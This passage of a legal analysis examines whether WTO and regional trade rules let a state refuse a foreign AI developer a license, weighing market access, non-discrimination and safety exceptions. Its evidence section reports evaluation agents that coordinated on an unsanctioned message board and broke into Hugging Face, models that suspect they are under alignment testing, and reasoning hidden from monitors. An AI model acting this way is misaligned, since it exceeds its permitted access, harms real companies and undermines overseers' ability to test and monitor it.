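Governments read trade commitments broadly or narrowly depending on their interests. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to ban US downloads of TikTok and WeChat, two Chinese-owned apps. China had wanted a narrow reading of its own schedule entry on music. But it argued, as Peng describes, that US commitments on computer services, telecommunications, advertising and other sectors covered the apps. It never took the argument to a panel. Australia and Canada proposed an understanding on the scope of computer services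 in 2007, but WTO members have not settled that scope.

### Training a model and supplying one

All this concerns the supply of a model. Whether trade commitments also cover training one is less certain.

GATS covers only measures "affecting trade in services", and when F trains a model in its own data center for its own use, it has no customer. A car maker that designs an engine in its own laboratory is not selling research services, and F's training looks similar. On this view, A could forbid training above the threshold without triggering any GATS obligation, and D would have no complaint until F tried to sell something.

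The reply relies on GATS's definition of supplying a service, which includes production as well as sale and delivery, and on tribunals' broad reading of "affecting". Chen cites *EC – Bananas III*, in which rules on importing bananas came under GATS because they affected banana distributors. By the same reasoning, a ban on training can affect the sale of access to the model that F would have trained. Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, similarly concludes that GATS applies to AI-specific policies to the extent that they affect trade in services.

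A might answer that training produces a model, not a service, and that the service comes later, each time the model responds to a query. The model is then more like the machinery in a factory. This distinction is fair but only partly helps A, because a rule that denies a supplier its essential machinery still affects what it can supply. The connection between training and supply is strongest when F trains a model specifically to sell access to it, and it weakens as the sale becomes more distant or uncertain.

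A developer's purpose therefore matters:

- **Training for a client.** F trains a model on another company's behalf and charges for the work. This is a service in its own right, and Chen counts training offered through the cloud as one.
- **Training for later sale.** F trains a model that it plans to offer to customers. A ban probably affects trade in services, although no WTO tribunal has ruled on the point.
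- **Training for internal use.** F uses the model only for its own research. GATS probably does not protect F here, unless the results feed into services that F sells.

China's registration rules make a similar distinction by excluding purely internal research. An AI developer license could not easily exclude it, because a theft or an accident can happen inside the company before the first sale.

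Even a ban on purely internal training might affect someone else's trade. If F rented computers from a foreign cloud company, that company would lose a customer because of the ban, and its home state might have its own complaint. So A cannot assume that the part of its license covering training is outside GATS, though D's case is weaker on training than on supply.

### Agreements that cover whatever they do not exclude

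GATS uses a "positive list" for market access and national treatment, which means that members list the sectors they open. Many newer agreements, including the CPTPP and the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), instead apply their services obligations to every sector except those that a party has reserved in an annex. These agreements therefore cover new services automatically. Under them, D would not need to prove that access to an AI model is data processing, and A would have to find a reservation that applies.

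According to Peng, New Zealand limited its CPTPP market access commitments on cross-border services to what it had already promised under GATS, so all the GATS classification problems return. Japan reserved the right to restrict services that its government did not recognize, and had no reason to recognize, when the agreement took effect. It made a similar reservation for services that were not technically feasible at that date. Peng thinks the Chinese music case influenced this wording.

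The CPTPP took effect at the end of December 2018. Language models existed by then, but none could do what today's largest models do. If Japan refused F a license, it could argue that F's service was not feasible in 2018, and F's home state would answer that remote data processing had been feasible for decades. The two sides would again dispute whether old words cover new technology, but this text favors the regulator. Australia's reservations, by contrast, include narrow ones for the sale of tobacco, alcohol and firearms, which it could not use against an AI developer.

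Both agreements also protect transfers of information across borders for business. Using F's online service requires sending it data, so refusing F a license could interfere with this right too. But the CPTPP makes its digital rules subject to the reservations in its services chapter, so a party that has reserved the right to exclude a service keeps that right despite the clause on data.

For a subsidiary, the main rules are in the investment chapters, which cover investments in general and not only service suppliers. Such a chapter could therefore protect F's data center even if it trained only models that nobody outside F would use.

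### Coverage of Firm F

F's online sales to customers in A are probably cross-border trade in computer services, since the panel in *US – Gambling* treated internet delivery as an ordinary form of cross-border supply. The World Economic Forum raises the possibility that a user who visits a foreign supplier's website has in effect traveled abroad to consume the service, which would instead put F's sales under the second mode of supply.

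If A's schedule resembles the American or European one, A has committed to both market access and national treatment for these sales. If it resembles India's, D has no market access claim over them. Cross-border entries are often generous. According to Peng, about 30 percent of members' market access commitments for this mode have no limitations, compared with 15 percent for commercial presence. Negotiators could be generous because few services crossed borders electronically at the time.

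F's subsidiary needs a separate analysis, as the payments case showed. Even if A left online sales unbound, it may have opened the sector to foreign companies that establish themselves in A. The subsidiary could then claim protection when it sells access to models that run in its data center. Its training would probably be protected too if it produced models for those customers, but not if F used the data center only for internal research.

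Coverage does not depend on why A refused the license, since the refusal stops the same service on any of the three grounds. If A's schedule does not cover that service, D could still complain if A licensed similar developers from other countries, because most-favored-nation treatment applies even in sectors that A never opened.

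## Whether requiring or refusing a license breaches trade obligations

If A has made commitments in F's service sector, D can rely on the rules on market access, national treatment and licensing as well as on most-favored-nation treatment. A refusal may comply with one of these obligations and still breach another, because each has its own test.

### Market access

Market access is a narrower duty than its name suggests. The WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (1995) lists six kinds of limit that a member may not adopt in a committed sector unless its schedule reserves them:

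- limits on the number of suppliers, through quotas, monopolies, exclusive rights or an "economic needs test", which admits newcomers only if the market needs them
- limits on the total value of transactions or assets
- limits on the number of service operations or the quantity of output
- limits on the number of people employed
- requirements to use a particular legal form, such as a joint venture
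- ceilings on foreign ownership

In sectors that a country has committed to open, Article XVI of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) forbids a list of market access limits, even if they apply equally to domestic firms. The list doesn't include tests of safety or competence, so a country can require a license and attach such conditions to it under this article. The panel in *US – Gambling* treated the list as complete, but the WTO Appellate Body left open whether the market access duty extends beyond it.

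A cap on the number of licenses would clearly breach trade obligations. If A issued five licenses and refused F a license because none remained, that would be a quota, even if A's regulator could safely supervise only five developers.

A refusal is harder to classify because it states no number. The United States similarly argued that its gambling laws could not be "numerical quotas" because they contained no numbers. The Appellate Body disagreed, reasoning that zero is a quantity, so a complete ban limits the number of suppliers to zero. Guidelines that negotiators used in 1993 to draft their schedules supported this reading, since they gave nationality requirements as an example of a limit equivalent to a zero quota. The panel had also pointed out that, on the American view, a law banning all foreign services would escape the rule only because it named no figure.

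Many trade lawyers dislike this reasoning. A comment for the American Law Institute's project on WTO case law compares the ban on online gambling to an entry exam for lawyers or a minimum-capital requirement for banks. All of these rules keep some suppliers out, and the comment argues that the drafters of GATS cannot have meant to treat every such rule as a quota. Regan's *A Gambling Paradox* (2007) argues that a total ban is not a quota if it applies regardless of origin. Irwin and Weiler (2008) accept the result but criticize how the Appellate Body reached it. They note that under the rules for goods, a complainant would have had to show discrimination.

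The ruling creates the most difficulty for a moratorium. If A stopped everyone from selling access to models above a certain size, D could call the ban a zero quota even though A's own developers had to stop too. A license that developers can earn by passing an audit looks more like the entry exam. If F fails, the market has one fewer supplier, but the license doesn't limit how many others may pass. The Appellate Body expressly declined to draw a general line between limits on quantity and standards of quality, so this defense is good but not certain to succeed. It would be much weaker if no developer could pass the audit.

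Refusing F a license because D has not joined the agreement is closer to the nationality requirement in the 1993 guidelines. No company from D can qualify, whatever it does, so the quota for D's companies is effectively zero.

If A suspects state control, much depends on how it has written its rule. A cap on foreign shareholding is on the list of forbidden limits. An individual finding that F takes orders from D's government involves no percentage and is easier to defend as an assessment of the applicant. D would probably answer that A's rule effectively sets a zero quota for foreign suppliers. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, made that argument to US trade officials about the sovereignty requirements in a draft EU cybersecurity certification scheme. Its argument is advocacy, and no WTO panel has ruled on the scheme.

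D faces another problem with the part of the license that covers training. Under a footnote in GATS, the rule against output quotas does not apply to limits on a service's inputs. A could argue that the computation used in training is an input. D would then have to argue that the refusal limits the number of suppliers.

### Most-favored-nation treatment and the Argentine case

If A licenses developers from states inside the agreement but refuses F because D is outside it, D's most obvious claim is that A denied it most-favored-nation treatment. GATS requires A to give that treatment to like services and suppliers "immediately and unconditionally". According to the WTO, members could seek exemptions only when GATS entered into force or when they joined, so A cannot now add one for AI to its list.

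The closest precedent is *Argentina – Financial Services*. Delimatsis and Hoekman describe it in *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS* as the first financial services dispute to reach the Appellate Body. In 2013 Argentina divided other countries into those that cooperated with it on tax transparency and those that did not. A country counted as cooperative if it had signed an agreement to exchange tax information and the exchange worked in practice, or if it had started negotiating an agreement.

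Panama challenged eight Argentine measures that treated companies from non-cooperative countries worse. One taxed interest that Argentines paid to foreign lenders. The rate was 35 percent for everyone, but Argentina presumed that 43 percent of the interest was profit if the lender was in a cooperative country, and that all of it was if the lender was in a non-cooperative one. The effective rates were therefore 15.05 percent and 35 percent. Other measures put extra conditions on reinsurers, on foreign companies registering a branch in Buenos Aires, and on investors taking their money home. Argentina said it was protecting itself against tax evasion and money laundering, in line with international recommendations.

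In September 2015 the panel found that all eight measures breached most-favored-nation treatment. Argentina had undermined its own defense by moving Panama to the cooperative list after the case began, although the two countries had no agreement to exchange information and were not negotiating one. Other countries on the list did not exchange tax information with Argentina either. The panel said this made it impossible to test whether access to information explained the different treatment. It concluded that the difference was due to origin, and that suppliers from the two groups of countries were therefore "like".

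Argentina appealed, and in April 2016 the Appellate Body overturned that conclusion. It explained in the WTO's *Argentina* (2016) that services and suppliers are "like" if they are in a sufficiently competitive relationship. A tribunal can look at the characteristics of the service and the supplier, customers' preferences and how the service is classified. The complainant can skip this comparison only if the measure distinguishes exclusively by origin. The panel had presumed likeness without finding that Argentina's measures did so.

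Third World Network reported that this error invalidated the findings against all eight measures. White & Case notes that the Appellate Body did not itself decide whether the suppliers were "like". Argentina therefore avoided a ruling against it, but its list was not found lawful.

According to *Guest Post on Argentina* (2015), written before the Appellate Body ruled, the panel thought a tribunal should consider regulatory concerns, such as access to tax information, when deciding whether treatment is less favorable. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that such concerns belong under the exceptions.

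A's agreement would divide the world in much the same way. F, like a Panamanian bank, would suffer because of something only its government could change. A would say that it distinguishes developers by whether it can inspect them, and that their origin is incidental. If a tribunal agreed, D could not presume likeness. It would have to show that F competes with the foreign developers A has licensed, which should be fairly easy if customers in A can switch between their models. A might answer that customers prefer developers who have undergone international inspections, but it would need market evidence.

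Once D has shown likeness, A has little left to argue under this duty, because F cannot sell while its licensed competitors can. A's reasons for wanting inspections could still matter, but only under an exception.

Argentina's system was less strict than A's in one way. It originally banned reinsurers from non-cooperative countries, but by 2014 it admitted those overseen by a home supervisor that had signed a cooperation memorandum with Argentina's supervisor. The panel rejected Panama's separate claim that these conditions were a forbidden quota. A could offer F a similar alternative, such as letting A's inspectors into F's facilities in D. This would improve A's position on both market access and most-favored-nation treatment.

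If A refuses F a license because F failed an audit, A should have no difficulty as long as it gives every foreign developer the same audit and pass mark. Refusing F because of suspected state control is riskier, because A would have to investigate developers from other countries as carefully as it investigated F and refuse them on comparable evidence. A rule that barred only companies under the influence of D's government would distinguish by origin on its face.

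### Recognizing another state's license

An AI agreement would probably let a developer use a license from one party in the others, so that it would not have to repeat the same audit in each country. GATS allows such recognition even though it favors developers from the countries whose licenses are recognized. A member may recognize another country's licenses by agreement or on its own initiative, but it may not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised restriction on trade.

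Recognition also gives outsiders some rights. If A recognizes licenses under an agreement, it must give other interested WTO members an adequate opportunity to negotiate joining that agreement or a comparable one. If A recognizes a country's licenses without an agreement, it must let D try to show that D's licenses should be recognized too. A must also notify the WTO before negotiations on a recognition agreement reach a substantive stage, so that other members can ask to take part. A would have trouble meeting these conditions if the agreement were limited to a closed group of AI powers, and much less trouble if it were open to any state that accepts its inspections.

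If D had a fair chance to join and declined, A could refuse to accept D's license as proof that F is safe. But A could not use the recognition rules to avoid examining F, because those rules only cover whether A may rely on another regulator's work. F could still ask A to audit it directly. If A made a foreign license the only way into its market, it would be using recognition to exclude developers in a way that most-favored-nation treatment forbids.

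### National treatment

National treatment uses the same idea of likeness but compares F with A's own developers. A can discriminate in law, by openly treating foreign firms worse, or in effect, by applying identical rules that shift the conditions of competition in favor of domestic firms.

Likeness is hard to judge under some AI rules. In the 2022 thesis, Soprana considers whether an AI translator and a human translator are like suppliers and finds that the usual tests give no clear answer. A developer license mostly avoids this problem because F would compare itself with other AI developers. Soprana also reports that parties in earlier disputes proposed comparing suppliers by size, sales volumes or business model, and that panels rejected the idea. Those rejections make a computing threshold easier to challenge, because a large foreign developer above the threshold and a small domestic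 one below it could be like if they sell competing services. D would still have to show that the threshold favors A's firms.

The failed audit is again the easiest refusal for A to defend, although D could look for conditions that burden foreign developers more than domestic ones. A might accept only auditors with offices in A, or require a developer's security staff to be citizens of A. GATS does not require A to make up for disadvantages that come simply from being foreign, and F's cost of translating its records may be one of them. A citizenship requirement is harder to defend on this ground, because A has chosen to impose it.

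D has a stronger claim because it is not a party to the agreement. A's developers always meet this condition, since A is a party, while F cannot meet it without D's help. The condition therefore excludes only foreign firms, even if it looks neutral in A's statute.

Refusing licenses over suspected state control would also produce unequal treatment if A only worried about foreign governments. A rule against control by any government, including A's, would be easier to defend, but a state that funds its own AI developer would be unlikely to want such a rule. A might argue that a developer it controls poses no danger to it, which is a sensible security argument but does not make the treatment equal.

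Two limits on national treatment could help A. Under GATS, a member whose measure conflicts with both market access and national treatment need only write its reservation in the market access column, where it counts for both. If A left cross-border computer services "unbound" there, as India did, it could argue that it may exclude F's online sales even on discriminatory terms. Market access, national treatment and most-favored-nation duties also don't cover government purchasing for official use. According to the law firm William Fry, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act would close parts of the market mainly in the public sector, and tenders could give up to 15 of 120 points for "Union added value". A could similarly decline to buy F's models for its ministries, but this exclusion would not protect a developer license, which also affects private customers.

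### Studies of the EU's bans on AI uses

No WTO member has brought a dispute over an AI license, and the nearest academic work concerns the EU AI Act. The act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring and systems that manipulate vulnerable people. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) finds that these bans could conflict with both GATS and the WTO agreement on technical rules for goods (TBT), because they may restrict market access and may discriminate between like services or products. Fang's *The Legality of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act under GATS Rules* also finds that the bans may conflict with GATS, but argues that the EU could escape liability in some circumstances.

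The potential conflict depends partly on the EU's schedule. Soprana's 2022 thesis uses the example of software that assesses students, which the draft act treated as high-risk. Most EU states had fully opened cross-border secondary education, but Cyprus, Finland, Malta and Sweden had made no commitments in that sector. The same EU rule might therefore breach Italy's commitments but not Finland's.

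In *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, Sekine (2024) argues that WTO rules do not suit AI and make the EU's AI Act difficult to evaluate. The rules are an awkward fit, but a panel would still have to apply them.

These studies apply only partly to F. A ban on social scoring stops everyone from offering a particular service, so *US – Gambling* is directly relevant to it. Refusing a license keeps out one company but leaves the service legal. The market access claim is therefore weaker, and the case depends more on whether A treated F worse than others.

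### Objective criteria and fair procedure

A licensing requirement that meets the rules on quotas and discrimination can still breach the GATS rules on domestic regulation. D would have to show that A's criteria are not objective and transparent, that they are stricter than needed to ensure the quality of the service, or that the licensing procedure is itself a restriction. D would also have to show that nobody could reasonably have expected the requirement when A made its commitment.

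The test of reasonable expectations can favor either side. Hardly anyone in 1994 foresaw a license for training large models, which helps D. A can reply that states have long licensed dangerous activities, and that GATS recognizes their right to introduce new regulations.

It is also uncertain whether preventing a catastrophe counts as ensuring the "quality of the service", since a model can give customers excellent answers even if its developer stores it carelessly. Soprana notes that many existing service standards deal with health, safety and the environment, which supports a broad reading. On a narrow reading, a requirement to guard the model against theft could be more burdensome than necessary to ensure quality, even if it is sensible.

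International standards could help A, since a tribunal must take account of the ones A applies. But under GATS, standards count only if they come from organizations open to the relevant bodies of every WTO member. A standard from an AI agreement that admitted only invited states would not qualify.

Of the three possible reasons for refusing F, the audit fits these rules best, provided A publishes its criteria and applies them consistently. D's membership is objective and easy to verify, but it has little to do with F's ability to supply a safe service. Suspected control may be relevant to safety, but a test based only on whether officials distrust F would be neither objective nor transparent.

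F also has a right to have the refusal reviewed, whether or not A has made a commitment. The reviewing body need not be a court, and it may belong to the licensing agency if the review is in fact objective and impartial. Review is difficult when the refusal rests on secret intelligence. GATS does not oblige A to disclose confidential information if that would harm the public interest, but if A also withholds the evidence from the reviewer, the reviewer can do little more than repeat A's conclusion. A could let a security-cleared judge examine the evidence without showing it to F.

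GATS required members to negotiate fuller rules on licensing, but they never agreed on any that cover all services and all members. In December 2021 a smaller group completed its own disciplines on services domestic regulation. Under these, a regulator should give applicants an indicative timetable, tell them if an application is incomplete and, as far as possible, explain a refusal. It should not reject a new application merely because an earlier one failed. Licensing criteria must be objective and transparent, and the authority must make its decisions independently of the suppliers it regulates. This independence would matter if A relied on an industry body in which F's competitors had a say. The group left out a general requirement that licensing rules be no more burdensome than necessary.

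These disciplines began to take effect in February 2024. By then, more than 70 WTO members had joined the initiative, including the United States, the European Union, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, but India and South Africa had not. A participant is bound once the disciplines take effect in its own GATS schedule, generally for the sectors it has committed there. It must then apply them to all WTO members, so D could rely on them against A even if D had not joined. The disciplines would give F a better explanation and another chance to apply, but would not guarantee it a license.

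### Demands for source code

GATS does not forbid regulators from asking for source code, but several regional agreements do. Those bans would help F only if A and D both belonged to such an agreement.

The CPTPP bars a party from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by a person from another party. The ban covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure. The USMCA clause is broader and also protects algorithms expressed in source code, but it lets a regulator or court demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, with safeguards against disclosure.

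Under the USMCA wording, A could probably ask to see particular code while auditing F. A would have more trouble requiring every applicant to deposit all its code in advance, because that is hard to describe as a specific inspection. Under either agreement, F could not be sure that the clause protected its model's weights, because no programmer writes them. A safety auditor may want to examine the weights most. It is also debatable whether a customer who sends queries to F's servers is "using" F's software in A.

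Such clauses can influence AI law even when no one brings a dispute. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* reports on internal European Commission documents obtained by Kristina Irion, a law professor in Amsterdam. The Commission's trade department made several requests to the department drafting the AI Act. The draft's provisions on access to source code for authorities and outside auditors became narrower because of a digital trade agreement.

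The United States has sought similar protection in its newer trade deals. Its October 2025 agreement with Malaysia would prevent Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business there. Malaysia also agreed to consult Washington before entering a digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement would jeopardize essential American interests. An AI licensing agreement might not count as a digital trade agreement, but if it contained rules on data or software, Washington could argue that it did.

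### The duties and the three grounds

The table assumes that A has made full commitments for F's services and leaves exceptions aside.

| Duty | F failed the audit | D has not joined | A suspects state control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Probably no breach if developers can realistically pass | Probable breach, as a zero quota for D's companies | Breach if A uses a foreign ownership ceiling; otherwise uncertain |
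| Most-favored-nation treatment | No breach if all foreign developers face the same audit | Probable breach if F competes with licensed foreign developers | Breach if A accepts similar control by other governments |
| Recognition | A may insist on its own audit | A may reject D's license, but must give D a chance to negotiate | Little relevance |
| National treatment | Breach only if the audit favors A's firms in effect | Probable breach, since A's firms always qualify | Probable breach if only foreign governments count |
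| Domestic regulation | Probably no breach if criteria are public and objective | Possible breach, since the test ignores F's ability | Possible breach if the criteria are vague or review is ineffective |
| Source-code clause, if A and D have one | Possible breach if A demands code beyond a specific inspection | Little relevance | Possible breach if A demands code to check for state influence |

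## Whether safety and public-order exceptions can justify a refusal

If D proves that the refusal breaches GATS, A can still win by showing that one of the general exceptions in Article XIV excuses it. These exceptions apply to every GATS obligation, so they could excuse a zero quota as well as a breach of most-favored-nation treatment.

### The aims that Article XIV covers

Article XIV, which appears in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, has five paragraphs. Two concern taxation. The other three could help A, because they excuse measures that are necessary to:

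- protect public morals or maintain public order
- protect human, animal or plant life or health
- secure compliance with laws that are themselves consistent with GATS, including laws on fraud, privacy and safety

A footnote limits the public-order exception to cases of a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to one of society's fundamental interests. The panel in *US – Gambling* defined public order as the preservation of those interests, as reflected in a country's policy and law. It defined public morals as a community's standards of right and wrong.

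The exception for life and health fits best if A fears that a model could help someone create a disease or shut down a hospital's computers. The public-order exception is a better fit for attacks on banks or power grids. The exception for compliance with other laws mentions safety, but A would have to rely on a law other than its licensing law, such as a criminal ban on breaking into computers, and show that refusing F a license is necessary to enforce that law.

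### Necessity and the opening clause

A tribunal applies Article XIV in two steps, as the WTO Appellate Body explained in *US – Gambling*. A must first show that the refusal serves one of the listed aims and is necessary to achieve it. If A succeeds, the tribunal turns to the article's opening clause, the chapeau. A loses the exception if it applies its measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where like conditions prevail, or that disguises a restriction on trade.

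To count as necessary, a measure must be much closer to indispensable than to helpful. The tribunal weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, and how much the measure restricts trade. It then compares the measure with less restrictive alternatives. An alternative counts only if it would achieve A's chosen level of protection and A could use it in practice, without prohibitive cost or serious technical difficulties.

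A presents its evidence of necessity, D proposes alternatives, and A must then explain why they would not work. A does not have to think of and rule out every alternative itself. The tribunal considers A's description of its own law but makes an independent judgment.

### How the defense failed in *US – Gambling*

The United States defended its gambling laws as protection against money laundering, organized crime, fraud, and underage and compulsive gambling. The panel accepted that these concerns fell under public morals or public order. It also agreed that online betting posed special problems because transactions are fast, anonymous and international, and new suppliers can enter the market easily. But it wanted proof of each danger, and found no concrete evidence that online betting was especially vulnerable to organized crime.

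The panel nonetheless rejected the defense at the first step, because the United States had not taken up Antigua's offer to negotiate. The Appellate Body reversed this finding, reasoning that negotiations have an uncertain outcome and so a tribunal cannot compare them with a ban. Antigua had proposed no other suitable alternative, and the Appellate Body found the American laws necessary.

The United States lost at the second step because it did not meet its burden of proving that its ban applied to domestic companies as well as foreign ones. Its Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to let American companies take certain bets from people in other states by telephone or online. The United States replied that this civil statute could not override its criminal laws, but the Appellate Body did not decide whether that was correct.

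A could lose in the same way if its licensing law exempted a domestic developer, or even seemed to. It would need to explain any exemption for government laboratories, defense contractors or models already on the market. A should also be ready to argue that any discrimination is justified. The United States could have added this argument, but it argued only that it did not discriminate.

Antigua also complained of selective prosecution, naming four American companies that it said took remote bets without being prosecuted, while the United States had prosecuted and convicted an Antiguan operator. The Appellate Body thought these few cases proved little without evidence about the total number of suppliers and the general pattern of enforcement. Few companies develop the largest AI models, and five licensing decisions could cover most of the market, so D might find it easier than Antigua did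 to prove that A had singled out F.

### The Inflation Reduction Act ruling

In January 2026, a WTO panel rejected another American defense based on public morals. The case concerned the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 US law that gave tax credits to clean electricity projects and a bonus to projects that used American materials. *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* (Galbraith and Wu, 2026) explains that the bonus added 10 percentage points to the basic credit. To earn it, a project had to use only American structural steel and iron, and a minimum share of its manufactured components had to be American. That share started at 40 percent and was due to reach 55 percent in 2027.

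China brought the complaint, and the United States did not dispute that the bonus broke WTO rules. Its only defense was GATT's public-morals exception. It argued that the bonus protected American morals from Chinese conduct that included forced labor, theft, coercion and unfair competition. USTR's *Closing Statement of the United States* (2025) traced these morals to the Constitution and to laws ranging from the Sherman Act of 1890 to a 2021 act on Uyghur forced labor.

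The panel accepted that forced labor and theft were moral concerns, but found that the United States had not proved the other two. Zhou's *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* says the United States objected to a wider range of Chinese conduct than its own competition laws prohibited. The panel also held that concerns the United States had labeled economic or security concerns were not moral ones. China pointed out that the United States itself used executive orders and subsidies to pursue dominance in energy, AI and semiconductors, which made it harder to believe that Americans generally objected to such policies on moral grounds.

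The panel then found that the United States had not designed the bonus to protect public morals. The law did not mention morals. Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, notes that the commerce and treasury secretaries and members of the Senate had defended it in terms of energy security, supply chains and domestic manufacturing. The way the bonus worked did not suggest a moral purpose either. Projects that used Chinese steel still received the basic credit, and projects that used Canadian or Japanese steel lost the bonus just as those using Chinese steel did. Because the defense failed at this point, the panel did not consider necessity or the opening clause. The United States has appealed, but later panels may still find the reasoning persuasive.

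The ruling is a warning to a state that uses licensing to favor its own firms. If A's ministers had told parliament that the license would help A win the AI race, D would quote them. A could not easily repair the record after D complained. In an earlier textiles dispute that Naidu describes, Colombia said its measure was meant to fight money laundering. All its supporting statements dated from after the dispute began, and the panel gave them little weight.

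Favoring allied firms would avoid one weakness of the American bonus, which treated allies no better than China. But A would have to show that its distinction between allies and other countries reflects differences in safety. If A licensed allied developers after a lighter audit than it gave F, a panel could reasonably conclude that safety was not the purpose.

The 2026 ruling also weakens an argument about AI. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2021) considers sanctions against countries that use AI to violate fundamental rights or threaten other states' security. It argues that both concerns are very likely to count as public morals, but after the ruling that is doubtful for security. A could instead rely on public order, which GATS mentions but the GATT exception does not. A would still have to prove necessity, which the chapter largely assumes for sanctions that address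 a genuine concern.

### Evidence that AI is dangerous

By December 2026, A could produce considerable evidence that advanced models threaten public order, especially through cyberattacks. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

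D would point out that the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, that nobody was actively defending the network, and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The results are therefore mainly evidence of what could happen if someone stole a model or removed its safeguards. They support strict security requirements for developers but do not show that a well-protected model is too dangerous to sell.

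A could also cite an attack on a real company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Because this happened during an evaluation rather than customer use, it helps A explain why a license should cover what developers do internally as well as what they sell.

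Neither example involved loss of life, but a tribunal would probably not require it, because the footnote on public order requires a serious threat, not actual damage. The Appellate Body has described protecting human life against a life-threatening risk as "vital and important in the highest degree", so A should have little trouble showing that its aim is important.

None of this evidence is about F, but A does not need evidence about F to justify the license requirement itself. In *US – Gambling*, the United States did not need evidence about Antiguan companies, because it objected to remote betting wherever it came from. A could similarly rely on the dangers of all models above its threshold. But if A refuses F because of F's home country or owners, A needs evidence that these make F more dangerous. Both of A's best examples involve an American developer. If A had licensed that developer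 and refused F, D could use the same evidence against A.

### Less restrictive alternatives

D should avoid Antigua's mistake by proposing specific alternatives. The most obvious is to test each of F's models and block only the dangerous ones, as the MONITOR Act would in the United States. This is a strong alternative for F's online sales of models that it trains in D, because refusing F a license in A does not directly make that training safer. It is less convincing for F's data center in A, where a theft or accident could happen before a model is ready for testing.

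A could also question how much the tests reveal. The UK institute found that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends). A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently when it has no such suspicion. This weakens the case for testing as an alternative, but also the case for A's own audit if the audit relies on similar tests.

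Liability is a poorer substitute. A could let F operate and make it pay for any harm, perhaps with compulsory insurance. This would encourage F to be careful, but a court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and a catastrophe could cost more than F and its insurer could pay. If A has chosen to prevent such disasters, liability alone does not give it the same level of protection.

Monitoring is more promising at the data center, where A could station inspectors and require F to record what its models do. A could reply that the UK institute also found that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning. This reply would be weak if A relied on the same monitoring for developers it had licensed. According to the Appellate Body, a state's use of milder, lawful measures against similar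 conduct suggests that a milder alternative may be available.

D could also combine these proposals into a conditional license that requires model tests, inspectors at the data center and insurance. If F accepted all these conditions, A would have difficulty defending an outright refusal unless it could identify a danger that the conditions did not control.

### Whether A must negotiate first

*US – Shrimp* was a dispute over an American law that protected sea turtles. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect turtles in essentially the same way as American boats, by using nets with devices that let turtles escape. In its 1998 report, the WTO Appellate Body accepted that the law fell within an exception for conserving natural resources. But it found that the way the United States had applied the law breached the opening clause.

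The WTO's Appellate Body at first rejected the United States' ban on shrimp imports, partly because the United States had not seriously tried to negotiate with the countries that complained. The United States had concluded a treaty to protect sea turtles with other countries in the Americas, but proposed an agreement to the complainants only after the ban on their shrimp had taken effect. The Appellate Body noted that sea turtles migrate through many countries' waters, so protecting them requires cooperation. It later accepted the ban, after the United States had revised its guidelines and made serious, good-faith efforts to reach an agreement.

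This is consistent with *US – Gambling*, where the Appellate Body did not require the United States to negotiate, because that case dealt with negotiation under the necessity test, while *US – Shrimp* dealt with it under the opening clause. A can therefore call its license necessary without first negotiating with D. But if A negotiates with some countries and ignores D, a tribunal may regard the resulting treatment of F as unjustifiable discrimination. This risk is high for AI because people can use a model from almost anywhere, and because A, by joining an international agreement, has already shown that it thinks cooperation is needed.

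A should therefore make D a serious offer before it enforces the license against D's companies. The offer does not have to succeed, but one on terms D could not realistically accept, or one made after the refusal, would probably not be enough.

### Which refusal is easiest to defend

The failed audit gives A its best defense. If A's auditors found, for example, that F's employees could copy a model without anyone noticing, the refusal would directly address the risk of theft. Neither testing the finished model nor suing F afterward would prevent that theft. A should let F correct the fault and apply again, because a permanent ban would be harder to justify as necessary. It must also hold its own developers to the same standard. If the audit cannot distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones, A will struggle to show that refusing those who fail makes anyone safer.

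A refusal based on suspected state control is harder to defend. The danger could be real, for instance if D's government could order F to weaken a model's safeguards, but A has to prove its case to the tribunal with more than suspicion. A might have to reveal intelligence and explain why independent directors or outside inspectors would not be enough.

The United States avoided this problem in the Inflation Reduction Act dispute. The act excluded electric cars from a tax credit if a "foreign entity of concern", such as a company controlled by certain foreign governments, took part in their supply chain. USTR (2025) defended this exclusion on grounds of national security, not public morals. The panel never ruled on it, because China dropped that part of its complaint after the United States ended the credit. A would probably also rely on the security exception, which gives a government more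 freedom to decide what is necessary.

A would have the most trouble defending a refusal based on D's absence from the agreement. In *US – Shrimp*, the United States kept out shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats had used turtle-protection devices as effective as the American ones. The WTO Appellate Body found this difficult to reconcile with the aim of protecting turtles and thought the United States was more concerned with getting other governments to adopt its rules. F would be in the same position as those boats if it met all of A's safety standards and still could not get a license.

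A's best answer is that like conditions do not prevail in D, because A cannot verify what F does there, but this would not cover models that F trains in A. Offering to inspect F's sites in D would strengthen this defense as well as A's position on most-favored-nation treatment. If F or D then refused the inspections, A could base its decision on F's failure to prove that it was safe, and its case would be much closer to one where F had failed an audit.

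## Whether the WTO security exception can justify a refusal

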